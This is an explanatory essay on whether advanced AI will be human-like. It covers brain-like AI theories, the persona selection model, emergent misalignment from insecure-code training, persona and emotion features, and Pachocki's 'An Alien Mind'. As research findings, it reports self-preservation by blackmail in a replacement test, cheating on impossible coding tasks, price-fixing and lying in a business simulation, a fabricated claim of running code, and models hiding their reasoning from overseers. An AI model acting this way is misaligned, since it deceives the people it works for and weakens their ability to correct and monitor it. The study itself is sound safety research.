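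He later supported the prediction of brain-like AI with a theory of the brain as a universal learning machine. On this view, the newer parts of the brain are general-purpose learning systems whose functions depend mainly on experience. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022), he points out that in blind people, brain regions that normally handle vision can learn to locate objects by echo. He also cites evidence that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain with no new design. Since he believes evolution has brought brains close to the physical limits of efficiency, he expects engineers working under the same limits to arrive at similar designs.

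Cannell says that three things shape a learning system: its objective, its architecture and its training data. He expects the first two to converge on what brains have, and the data to be human because AI will learn from human culture, so he concludes that AI will be "familiar and anthropomorphic". This was a reasonable prediction about concepts and behaviour, but he also doubted that the transformer, the network design behind language models, would lead to AGI in its 2022 form. Unlike brains, transformers have very little recurrence, meaning that they rarely feed later results back into earlier stages of processing. Language models have since improved greatly, partly by writing out their intermediate reasoning and reading it back, which Cannell had expected to help, but not enough. If they reach AGI without becoming much more brain-like, he will have been right about the data but wrong about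 the architecture.

The argument about objectives supports human-like motives less than it seems to. Cannell thinks that every strong learner needs a drive towards empowerment, which means keeping as much influence as possible over what happens next. One common formula is

$$\mathcal{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

where $A$ is the agent's action, $S'$ is the situation that results, and $I$ measures in bits how much the choice of action reveals about the result. A robot in a room with four doors leading to four different rooms has two bits of empowerment. Locked in a cell where every action leaves it in the same place, it has none, and it also has none when switched off. Cannell explains human curiosity, ambition and love of wealth as mostly empowerment. But a paperclip maximiser would have reasons to keep its options open too, as Bostrom and Omohundro argued, so this drive doesn't make an AI particularly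 human. Cannell adds in a footnote that AGI will have little need of most human emotions and instincts.

He recognises that a drive for power is dangerous, and most of the 2022 programme is about replacing it. An AI would first seek empowerment for itself, since this helps it learn. As it came to understand other agents, its designers would find the part of its network that represented what those agents wanted and connect it to the AI's own goals. Cannell thinks evolution did something similar. Babies are born with a crude detector for face-like patterns. This helps older brain circuits find the much better face recognition that develops later and attach feelings to it. In the same way, simple signs of other people's emotions could help the brain find its learned model of their feelings.

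AIs are then tested in simulated worlds. At the end of one test, a victorious AI must choose between ruling its world permanently and dying to bring everyone else back to life. Cannell now wants worlds without a god who rewards good behaviour, because an AI expecting heaven might be kind out of self-interest, and the judges could not distinguish this from real kindness. He also wants magic to replace technology, so that the AIs never learn about computers. He calls the 2010 essay "prescient but flawed".

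The programme no longer fits the way companies build AI. It requires AIs that know nothing of our world during testing, but the leading language models have read a large part of the internet before anyone tests them. Cannell himself says that an AI that had done so could spoil the test. His wish for AIs to maximise *other people's* empowerment raises another problem. By his own account, an agent driven only by empowerment would keep accumulating wealth and rarely spend it on raising children. An AI that cared only about people's power might similarly discourage them from spending it on things they enjoy.

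Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also expects brain-like AI, replied to Cannell in November 2022. The two agree that most of the brain learns from scratch during life. In his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes separates this learning part from a much smaller "steering" part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies inborn drives such as hunger and the basis of compassion. Engineers could copy the learning part and give it any drives they liked. He argues that human data would not make up for missing social instincts, because some people grow up in ordinary families and cultures and understand others very well, yet feel no compassion for them.

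This is the better account of motives, and it narrows the disagreement, since Cannell's older circuits are close to Byrnes's steering part. They still differ on how much of this part engineers would have to copy. Cannell hopes that a general rule about helping others will be enough, while Byrnes wants to work out the human social instincts and build something like them. Byrnes still worries about what happens if nobody does. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from 2025, he still expected a brain-like kind of AI to replace language models and to be ruthless by default.

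Copying all human drives would also be risky. In a discussion of Cannell's theory, a critic said he would rather not have superintelligent AIs with paranoia, supreme ambition or tribal loyalty. A defender of the theory thought a paperclip maximiser unlikely, but curiosity and a desire for control are much simpler to specify, so an AI with those drives and no altruism would be a more likely mistake. Such an AI could have a brain-like architecture and human concepts but lack the motives that make people safe to live with.

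### The anthropomorphic AI dilemma

An argument from 2023, the anthropomorphic AI dilemma, holds that an AI as capable as people would create difficulties whether or not it was human-like. Its steps are roughly as follows:

1. An AI that can do nearly everything people can do either gets its abilities from mostly the same internal sources as people, or does not.
2. If it does, engineers can make it far more capable without much difficulty, and its abilities may grow very quickly.
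3. If it does not, people cannot work out what its thoughts mean by comparing them with their own.
4. Without that comparison, it will be hard to make the AI try to do what people want.

"Human-like" here refers to the sources of human ability, most of which nobody yet understands. An AI could share these sources without getting angry or being slow at arithmetic. The argument includes the caveat that a real system might be a mixture, so its first step leaves out some cases.

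The second step relies on advantages that a biological brain lacks. Software could hold more ideas at once, which would allow many more combinations: doubling the number of ideas from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 499,500 to 1,999,000. A useful habit of thought that took one scientist a lifetime to acquire could pass to ten thousand copies immediately. An AI could also work on questions that take longer than a human life to answer, and learn from the results.

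Emulation shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of this step. Copying a mind is easy once it runs on a computer, and speeding it up takes only better hardware. Enlarging it is harder, because an engineer who had scanned a brain without understanding it wouldn't know where to add neurons or how to connect them. More pairs of ideas also don't help much if each pair needs an experiment and the laboratory can do only ten a week. An AI that is nothing like a person, such as AlphaZero, can also be copied and sped up. The author thinks AI abilities will probably grow quickly in any case, so a non-human-like AI could bring both difficulties at once.

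The third step starts from how people understand one another. A coffee cup means much the same to two people, so each can make sense of how the other uses it. An AI that thinks differently may have something inside it that seems to match "coffee cup" but connects to the rest of its thoughts in unfamiliar ways. People could still learn its habits by watching it. But habits are a poor guide when circumstances change, and a very capable AI would keep changing its circumstances, for instance by inventing new technology.

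AlphaZero is partial evidence against this step because grandmasters learned some of its ideas. But they learned only teachable ones, and the rules of chess never change. Engineers also understand many things they can't imagine being, such as a power grid, but they rely on explicit theories, and nobody has a good theory of what happens inside a large neural network.

People may not understand an AI even if it is human-like. Con artists fool people whose psychology is nearly the same as their own. Nobody has ever lived as one of a million copies running at a thousand times normal speed, so ordinary experience gives us little basis for predicting how even a faithful emulation of a kind person would act in that situation. The author expects shared ways of thinking to help people understand a mind as it goes through such changes, which is plausible for small changes but untested for one this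 large.

The author lists further doubts. An AI might be easy to understand without sharing the sources of human ability. Law, negotiation or proof might constrain its behaviour even if nobody understood its thoughts, much as a buyer can enforce a contract with a stranger. Drexler tries to do this with inspectors and limited budgets. An AI might also be safe and useful without adopting human goals. These are possibilities rather than designs, but they are enough to make the fourth step a serious difficulty rather than proof that the task is hopeless.

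The author also describes a less obvious form of anthropomorphism, which is assuming that an AI will plan as people do, by starting with a promising outline and then filling in the details. People can learn to notice when they wrongly expect an AI to feel fear, but this assumption is easier to miss. Abstract habits like this are more likely than fear to appear in other minds, because the structure of problems may favour them. But people have only ever seen one kind of mind do science or run a government, so some of what looks like a requirement of intelligence may just be how humans happen to do it.

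## Language-model assistants: human-like characters

Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT became human-like through training on text, without anyone scanning a brain. The novels, news articles and web arguments used in pre-training are often about people, so predicting the next word well can depend on working out what somebody knows, wants or feels.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Claude's maker Anthropic, describes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. A version of Claude with no post-training continued the story by having David write her a lukewarm reference. The network was only predicting words, but the ending depends on David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of it. Training a network to predict stories encourages it to represent people, much as training one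 to predict Othello moves encouraged it to represent the board.

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a network learns in pre-training to simulate a huge number of characters, which they call personas. These include real people, fictional characters and science-fiction robots. Developers then format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the network writes the Assistant's lines. This works to some extent even before post-training. Post-training favours helpful and accurate lines, which refines the Assistant into a more definite character, and that character's traits largely explain how the finished product behaves. Others have proposed versions of this idea since at least 2022, and Marks and colleagues do not claim that it is original.

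On this account, the character is human-like, but the network that produces it may or may not be, just as we can't infer from Hamlet's indecision that Shakespeare was indecisive.

### The insecure-code experiments

The persona selection model predicts that each training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. The best-known evidence comes from Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

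Training data without code can have the same kind of effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on sets of bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Each set had this kind of effect, while good advice did not. After training on wrong car advice, the model answered a request for ten quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

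Wang and colleagues got similar results from reinforcement learning in which the only training signal was a score that rose for inaccurate answers. This training included no examples of a villain to imitate, so the network could presumably already produce a villainous character. Some of these models' written reasoning included references to a "bad boy" persona.

One way to picture this is as updating beliefs about who the Assistant is. If $c$ is a character, $x$ a request and $y$ the answer in the training data, then

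$$P(c\mid x,y)\propto P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

Characters likely to give that answer receive more weight. The table uses invented numbers for three characters who might be writing the code.

| Character | Weight before training | Chance of adding a security hole unasked | Weight after three examples | Weight if users asked for the holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professional | 98.9% | 1% | 0.3% | 98.9% |
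| Careless programmer | 1% | 20% | 27% | 1% |
| Saboteur | 0.1% | 60% | 73% | 0.1% |

Three examples are enough to make the saboteur the most probable of the three characters. If the users had asked for security holes, perhaps to teach a class, all three characters would have supplied them, so the examples would not help identify the writer. As this predicts, Betley and colleagues found that training on the same insecure answers did not make the model broadly hostile when the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose.

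*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a technique. The researchers put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it for testing. The models still learned to write insecure code but showed much less general hostility. A placebo instruction, which mentioned code but not flaws in it, did not reduce the hostility. Tan and colleagues suggest that if the prompt already makes an answer unsurprising, training puts less pressure on the network to change its general behaviour.

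But the hostility may only be hidden. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested models trained on *requested* insecure code, using questions worded like the training requests. GPT-4.1, which had scored almost zero on ordinary questions, now gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o only 0.3%. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of 90% unrequested insecure code and 10% helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions, but to 25% when a prompt told it to format the answer as Python code.

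These results support the idea that training selects among characters, but they make the Assistant look less like a single person, since few people would start praising Nazis because they were given a template to fill in. The results also suggest that training does more than simply update beliefs. According to the table's calculation, thousands of examples would almost eliminate the careful professional, yet three quarters of GPT-4o's answers stayed acceptable even with the Python prompt. Marks and colleagues also consider the view that training only updates beliefs somewhat too strong.

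Tan and colleagues also trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and this too produced some broad misalignment. This result is harder to explain, because it is not obvious what sort of villain would have such tastes. Someone could suggest a contrarian who enjoys annoying people, but would probably not have thought of this before seeing the result. The persona selection model depends on judgements about which traits go together, so it is most convincing when people make those judgements in advance.

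### Characters inside the network

Researchers can also look for the characters inside the network. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into many components, called features, each tending to respond to one kind of content. Wang and colleagues used one with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad answers. In ordinary web text, the feature with the most control over misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the normal GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

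Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar experiments on four models with public weights. They raised the rate of misaligned answers in normal models to as much as 62% by strengthening single features. They also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

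Milder traits work in much the same way. Marks and colleagues describe features for flattery, secrecy and sarcasm that respond to people showing those traits in text. Activating these features in an assistant makes it flattering, secretive or sarcastic. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. Helpful human professionals are close to the Assistant's end of this direction, which already exists before post-training.

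However, the Assistant also resembles some characters that are not human. Features for Amazon's Alexa and for video game characters are often active while an assistant talks to a user. Marks and colleagues also admit that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make researchers more likely to find evidence that favours their theory.

### Feelings, bodies and paperclips

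Assistants sometimes describe themselves as if they had bodies. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". This is weak evidence of a human character, since most explanations of the subject use the same words. In a stranger case, OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have copied a number wrongly from the screen. Similarly, a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

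Language-model assistants also express emotions. Claude models express joy after fixing difficult code and distress at repeated requests for harmful material. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning got worse when it did. Training could explain the joy, because Anthropic trains Claude to be warm and a cheerful assistant probably pleases the people who score its answers. Training is a less likely explanation for the panic, since there is no obvious reason to reward panic that makes a system play badly. Marks and colleagues think the network models the Assistant as something like a person and predicts that a person in that position would panic.

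Some of the Assistant's traits come from stories about machines. In one test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Nobody had trained it to want paperclips, but Bostrom's thought experiment made them the standard secret goal in writing about dangerous AI, so they were a likely completion.

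In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied the network activity behind the emotional language. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded the network's activity on each story. They then took the average activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the resulting direction an emotion vector. The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, though only one digit had changed.

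The vectors also affect what the model does. In one test, an AI at a fictional company learns from emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. The early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Slightly strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, while weakening it or strengthening "calm" reduced the rate to zero. On impossible programming tasks, strengthening "desperate" across a wider range raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%.

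Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and do not claim that Claude feels anything. They found no sign of a lasting mood in the network's activity. The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the next few words. The same vectors are used for the Assistant, the user and characters in stories. The network can still recover how someone felt from earlier text.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds only partial support for the comparison with human emotion. The same human emotion can produce quite different patterns of brain activity, whereas Claude's patterns are consistent. Human emotions also change what people pay attention to, how quickly they decide and what they are motivated to do, and the paper finds no comparable changes in Claude. However, the blackmail test shows that an emotion vector can change what Claude tries to achieve, at least within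 one conversation, though it doesn't show that Claude has anything like a grudge that lasts until the next one.

### What lies behind the character

Marks and colleagues are more confident that the Assistant matters than that it is all that matters. They describe a range of views on whether the network has aims of its own.

The "shoggoth" view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, is at one extreme. On this view, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons, much as an actor playing Hamlet could make him demand higher pay for actors. If this is right, knowing the Assistant's personality thoroughly would not be enough to predict what the system will do. In a situation very unlike its training, the network might stop playing the Assistant and pursue a goal that no human or fictional character would have.

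The "operating system" view, at the other extreme, holds that the network is a neutral simulator, with no more preference about what the Assistant does than the laws of physics have about what people do. Dangerous behaviour would then come from the simulated characters, and its motives would be familiar from human life and fiction, such as ambition or resentment. Any other odd behaviour would be a fault in the simulation.

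There are also positions in between. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep users talking. The network might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored, even though none of the characters wants to keep anyone talking. Marks and colleagues call this the "router" view. The aim of keeping users talking would belong to a fairly simple switching mechanism, and people could probably guess it from the training. The network might instead simulate a whole story in which a helpful assistant later becomes corrupt, because such stories often go that way.

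Some evidence counts against a strong shoggoth view. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. An agent with its own goals might have done something more purposeful. But a network with only pre-training would also have continued the file, and a clever agent might have no reason to do anything unusual with a request for a poem about cats.

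Other evidence counts against a purely neutral simulator. In one experiment, the user's message says that a coin will decide between a pleasant task and a harmful one, and breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued one such message with "heads", which meant the pleasant task, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Its pre-trained version usually gave the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the network was writing as the *user*. Supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the network itself has acquired these preferences, while supporters of the simulator view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters. Marks and colleagues conclude that these observations don't strongly favour either view.

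Marks and colleagues have a better argument for expecting the Assistant to account for most of the system's aims. A language model already has characters who pursue goals when post-training begins, and adapting one of them is probably easier than building a new agent. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour without a human character, as it did in AlphaZero, which started from random weights. The argument is strongest when post-training rewards things a helpful person might do, and weakens as training moves away from that.

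### A human shape for something that isn't human

The persona selection model has trouble explaining mistakes no person would make. Assistants that can do advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and changed its answer. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a network that simulates a sensible character badly, as a novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water might pass the mistake on to a fictional chemist. This is plausible, but if every inhuman act counts as bad simulation, no behaviour could refute the theory. The theory would be more convincing if it could predict which mistakes would be inhuman.

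Some critics accept that assistants have human-like characters but think this is a poor choice. A person has one body and one continuous life, so it is usually clear what "I" refers to. When Claude uses the word, it could mean one reply, one conversation, the weights behind millions of conversations, or the whole series of models. A character modelled on people may treat the end of a conversation or the release of a new version as death, although the developer can keep the weights and run them again. In some transcripts of the blackmail test with the "desperate" vector strengthened, the model describes replacement as destruction. An assistant that thought of itself as one of many temporary copies might have less reason to panic.

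The critics also warn of a feedback loop. Users who expect an assistant to be an individual that fears death may prompt it to answer as if it were one, and those conversations can end up in the training data of later models.

There are also good arguments for giving assistants human-like characters. People have thousands of years of experience judging and getting along with human characters, and none with minds that exist in many copies. Human writing also gives a network many examples of honesty and kindness to learn from, but few of beings comfortable with being switched off. Some sense of self is probably useful to any system that has to keep track of its own plans, though it need not include fear of death.

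As a compromise, Marks and colleagues suggest keeping the good human traits and writing new examples for situations that people never face. They want training data to include AI characters who are comfortable with being switched off, having no lasting memory and working alongside many copies of themselves. This seems sensible, but it depends on the network learning the new attitudes thoroughly. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can pass the usual tests and still behave quite differently when the wording changes.

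Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the longer post, describes human-like behaviour as the default and says Anthropic has no method for producing an assistant without it. This is strong evidence about the products of current methods, but it is not evidence that advanced AI *must* be human-like, because those methods start from human text and the company wants an assistant people can talk to.

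### When it helps to think of an assistant as a person

If the persona selection model is roughly right, treating an assistant as a person can be useful even to someone who is sure that it isn't one. For example, a developer who wants an assistant to keep its instructions secret could train it to deny having any, or to say that it can't share them. Both answers protect the secret, but the denial is a lie, so training on it may produce a character more willing to lie about other things. Marks and colleagues compare the insecure-code results to the difference between praising a child for bullying and for playing a bully in a school play. Someone who saw the assistant only as a text-processing tool would have had little reason to expect such a difference.

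For the same reason, they recommend treating the Assistant as if its welfare mattered, whether or not it is conscious. Otherwise, a network trained on text about mistreated workers might simulate a resentful worker.

*Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* argues that comparing AI with people could also make the public more cautious, because people pursue goals, deceive one another and are sometimes dangerous in proportion to their abilities. Few people expect this of ordinary software such as a spreadsheet. But the comparison can also make AI seem safer than it is. Social instincts restrain most people, and AI may lack them, so a polite and thoughtful AI could be more dangerous than a person who behaved the same way. A commenter added that some people have already fallen in love with chatbots, which is unlikely to make them more cautious.

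Judging an assistant's state by its tone can also fail. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "desperate" vector in a programming task, the model cheated more often, but its writing showed no clear sign of desperation. A calm tone is only moderately good evidence of a person's state, and it seems to be worse evidence of an assistant's.

Marks and colleagues themselves describe how a system could deceive a user even though none of the characters it simulates is lying. In their example, a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, so someone looking for a dishonest character would not find one, but the user would still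 come away with a false belief about what the system knows.

Thinking of an assistant as a person is therefore most reliable for ordinary conversations and for guessing how training will change its character. It is much less reliable for predicting what the system would do with abilities or opportunities that no person has had.

### How the language prediction has fared

In 2010, jacob_cannell predicted that a highly intelligent AI would have to understand human language, and that this would make its design human-like. The prediction has largely come true for outward behaviour. Assistants chat, joke and apologise, though they make some very unhuman mistakes. The prediction has held up about as well for concepts. The networks have features for sarcasm and secrecy, and their emotion vectors differ mainly in how pleasant and intense the emotions are, as human emotions do. But AlphaZero acquired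 some human chess concepts without any language, so language is not the only source of shared concepts.

The prediction has done worst on cognitive architecture, although he argued for this part most directly. Language models learned to use language well without a design much like a brain's. They can look directly back at any earlier word in the text they are working on, and they seem to keep track of emotions that way, with no lasting mood. Language constrained what the networks had to represent far more than how they were built.

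jacob_cannell expected a human-like architecture, possibly without human emotions. Language models instead show human-like emotional patterns in an architecture that is not very human-like. These patterns can change what an assistant does, as the blackmail test showed, but it is unknown whether they amount to stable motives that could keep a project going for years.

This also counts against part of ata's argument. ata thought that an AI could resent people only if it had an implausibly human-like architecture, but a network that has learned from enough resentful characters can simulate one without that architecture. Engineers do not have to build in a wish for status or revenge, because stories about hostile machines can enter the training data without anyone intending it. jacob_cannell did not explain how his self-fulfilling prophecy would work, and this provides a mechanism. Tice and colleagues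 found in 2026 that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to pre-training data made the resulting assistants behave worse, while descriptions of well-behaved AI made them behave better.

None of these results shows that a human-like character could dismantle Mercury. Running the mines would be very different from conversation, and Marks and colleagues suggest that training an AI to operate machinery in hundreds of scattered factories, for example, might make it less like a character from human text.

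## Agents trained on results: where the likeness weakens

Pre-training rewards a network for matching what a person wrote, including the person's mistakes, while reinforcement learning on results rewards whatever works. When asked to repair a program that fails its tests, a model trained only to imitate writes the repair a programmer would most likely write. A model trained on results gets the same reward for that repair, for a strange one that no programmer would think of, and for one that passes the tests without fixing the program.

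Companies rarely start this training from random weights, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. They start from a pre-trained language model, and one common method charges a price for moving away from it. Training then looks for the behaviour $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=E_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the pre-trained model's behaviour, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have moved apart, and $\beta$ is the price of each unit of distance. The best behaviour uses each method $y$ with probability

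$$\pi^{*}(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The table applies this to an invented case. The pre-trained model uses a textbook method 99% of the time and an odd method 1% of the time. The textbook method works in 60% of attempts, and the odd method works in 90%.

| Price of moving away ($\beta$) | Share of the odd method after training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 84% |
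| 0.02 | Over 99.99% | 90% |

A large penalty for departing from human habits keeps the model close to them even when something else works better, while a small one lets the model abandon them almost completely. But training can only strengthen what the model tries, and if the odd method had started with a chance of one in a trillion, the model would probably never have tried it. Starting from human text therefore limits how far training can move the model from human methods, at least until many small changes have made stranger methods more likely.

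Researchers disagree about how much this kind of training teaches. Marks and colleagues describe a common view that it mostly draws out abilities the network already has. For example, a pre-trained model may be able to write excellent code but often writes mediocre code because much of its training code was mediocre. The evidence they cite is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pre-training data, while Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to gain new abilities.

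If post-training can teach a network new behaviour, doing far more of it gives the network more chances to develop aims that belong to none of its human-like characters. Marks and colleagues expect this, but they did not notice their persona selection model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training. They were reporting an impression, not a measurement, and they published it in February 2026, before the events described below. They also point out that text about earlier chatbots keeps entering the training data, so each generation learns more about what an AI assistant is like. That could keep the character consistent as training changes.

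### "An Alien Mind"

The best-known argument that the likeness is superficial is *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki recalls a night in 2023 when early results convinced him that training models to reason would keep working at larger scales. He and a colleague spent that night trying to take in that they would live to see machines much smarter than themselves.

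His first point is that developers grow AI more than they design it, by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. They can find small mechanisms inside the result, much as neuroscientists do in brains, but nobody can fully describe how the whole thing works. OpenAI's largest training runs are experiments, and the results sometimes surprise the people running them.

This distinguishes AI from ordinary software more than from people. Natural selection also repeats a simple step many times, and it produced the brain without a designer. An unfamiliar origin can also lead to a familiar result. AlphaZero arrived at the usual values of the chess pieces, though no human player has learned chess the way it did.

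Pachocki's second point is stronger. He argues that machine intelligence isn't directly comparable with ours, so there is no single scale on which an AI reaches human level. Present methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure, so an AI's abilities are uneven. An AI can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. Mining Mercury, for example, does not require skill at comforting people.

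Third, an AI may not extend what it has learned as a person would. A child who learns not to lie to her parents will usually have some idea that she shouldn't forge their signatures either. Pachocki says that developers can't assume an AI will generalise from principles in this way, because its intelligence comes from a different process. The problem grows as AI becomes more capable, because it then works in situations less like those it trained on.

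He describes two ways companies try to give models good values. One is to reward behaviour that fits a written set of principles, which works well on average but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. The other is to rely on what the model learned from human text, for example by selecting a decent character, as the persona selection model suggests. Further training can undo the second approach. He writes that if developers train a model with generally "aligned" thoughts hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn motivated reasoning that bends those thoughts to reach the goal.

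The table shows how this could happen. Suppose a model usually reasons that a shortcut would be dishonest, but occasionally produces an excuse for why the rule doesn't apply this time. If taking the shortcut earns more reward, training strengthens both the excuse and the shortcut, and the model might still sound conscientious throughout.

The result is a familiar human vice, since people also talk themselves into things, especially when the rewards are large. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise the profits of a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, as human managers have done. So pressure for results can wear away a system's good character without making the system less human-like. It becomes less human-like only if that character is replaced by desires or thoughts that no person would have.

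Pachocki offers little evidence that readers can check. He says only that a non-OpenAI model "likely" showed this bending in recent cybersecurity incidents. He has access to unpublished results, but he works for a company that competes to build these systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* in *Fortune*, argues that the essay is circular because its best argument for building more powerful AI is the need to defend against powerful AI. That is a fair criticism of Pachocki's advice, but it doesn't affect his account of what the systems are like.

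### Calculating one way, explaining another

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the rough size of the answer, another calculated that the last digit was 5, and combining these results gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had apparently learned that explanation from human writing but developed its own way of calculating.

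Other calculations look stranger. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models can represent the days of the week as points on a circle and use the circle in calculations. A model can find the day four days after Friday by moving four sevenths of the way around the circle.

These findings are evidence that the models process information differently from people, but the concepts involved, such as last digits and weekdays, are human ones. People also have a gap between method and explanation, since they recognise a face in an instant but give poor accounts of how they did it. The addition result does show that a model's explanation of itself can be more human-like than the process it is meant to explain.

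The written reasoning that models produce before answering is better evidence, because the model uses it as working memory to calculate the answer. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the content of this reasoning, so that training gives the model no incentive to disguise it. But Pachocki says the company can rely on this reasoning less and less. Models now mix it with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing their reasoning down.

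The last of these changes matters most for likeness because it moves thinking out of human language. Some researchers worry about "neuralese", a private language that would help a model succeed at its tasks but mean nothing to human readers. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their theory predicts this. The reasoning should stay readable if the network treats it as the Assistant's thoughts, but it might not if the network treats it as scratch work.

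### Concepts that people lack

Pierucci and colleagues suggest that language models may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. This would be a greater departure from human thinking than unusual abilities or goals, or ideas that people wouldn't have thought of but can follow once someone explains them.

Part of their case is a counting argument. At any moment, a network's internal state is a list of numbers. Any set of possible states defines a distinction, between the states in the set and those outside it. One such set might contain all the states in which the network is representing Paris. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of all possible states and is infinite, then Cantor's theorem says that it has more subsets than members:

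$$|\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})|>|\mathcal{Z}|$$

Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so one could in principle list them all in order of length. No such list could include every subset of an infinite set. Some distinctions among the network's states must therefore lack any description in English, mathematics or computer code.

Real computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a network running on one has a finite number of states, $N$, and $2^N$ possible distinctions. Each distinction can be described by listing the states it includes, but the list may be too long to use. Even a network of ten units that are each on or off has 1,024 states and about $1.8\times10^{308}$ distinctions. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are only about $2.7\times10^{295}$ texts of 200 characters, so at most one distinction in nearly seven trillion could have its own description of that length.

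However, a row of ten light switches has exactly as many distinctions as the toy network, and nobody thinks it has alien thoughts. The same calculation can also be done for a human brain. Pierucci and colleagues accept that nearly all these distinctions are arbitrary and have no significance for the network. A distinction counts as a representation only if the network reliably tracks it and uses it. Only experiments can show whether any trained network has even one representation that people are unable to understand. Counting distinctions can't show this, just as counting possible minds couldn't show which ones developers will build.

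They do have a good explanation for why researchers might have missed such representations. Many methods begin with a human concept, such as refusal or flattery, and search the network for it. Researchers tend to judge even methods that begin with the network by whether people can label the results sensibly. Finding mostly familiar concepts this way is weak evidence that the rest are familiar too. The same problem weakens some of the evidence that assistants are human-like, though not the finding that strengthening the "desperate" vector changed what Claude did.

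Pierucci and colleagues suggest searching for internal patterns that recur in many contexts, that change the model's behaviour when researchers alter them, and that nobody can label convincingly. In one of their imaginary examples, the same feature responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Broken expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the network might be using something more exact.

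It would be hard to show that no human concept fits, and not just that nobody has thought of one yet. People invent concepts all the time, and grandmasters learned several from AlphaZero, so it would be safer to claim that a distinction had no name *so far*. Language models' concepts are also likely to overlap heavily with human ones, because the models learn mostly from human text, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge.

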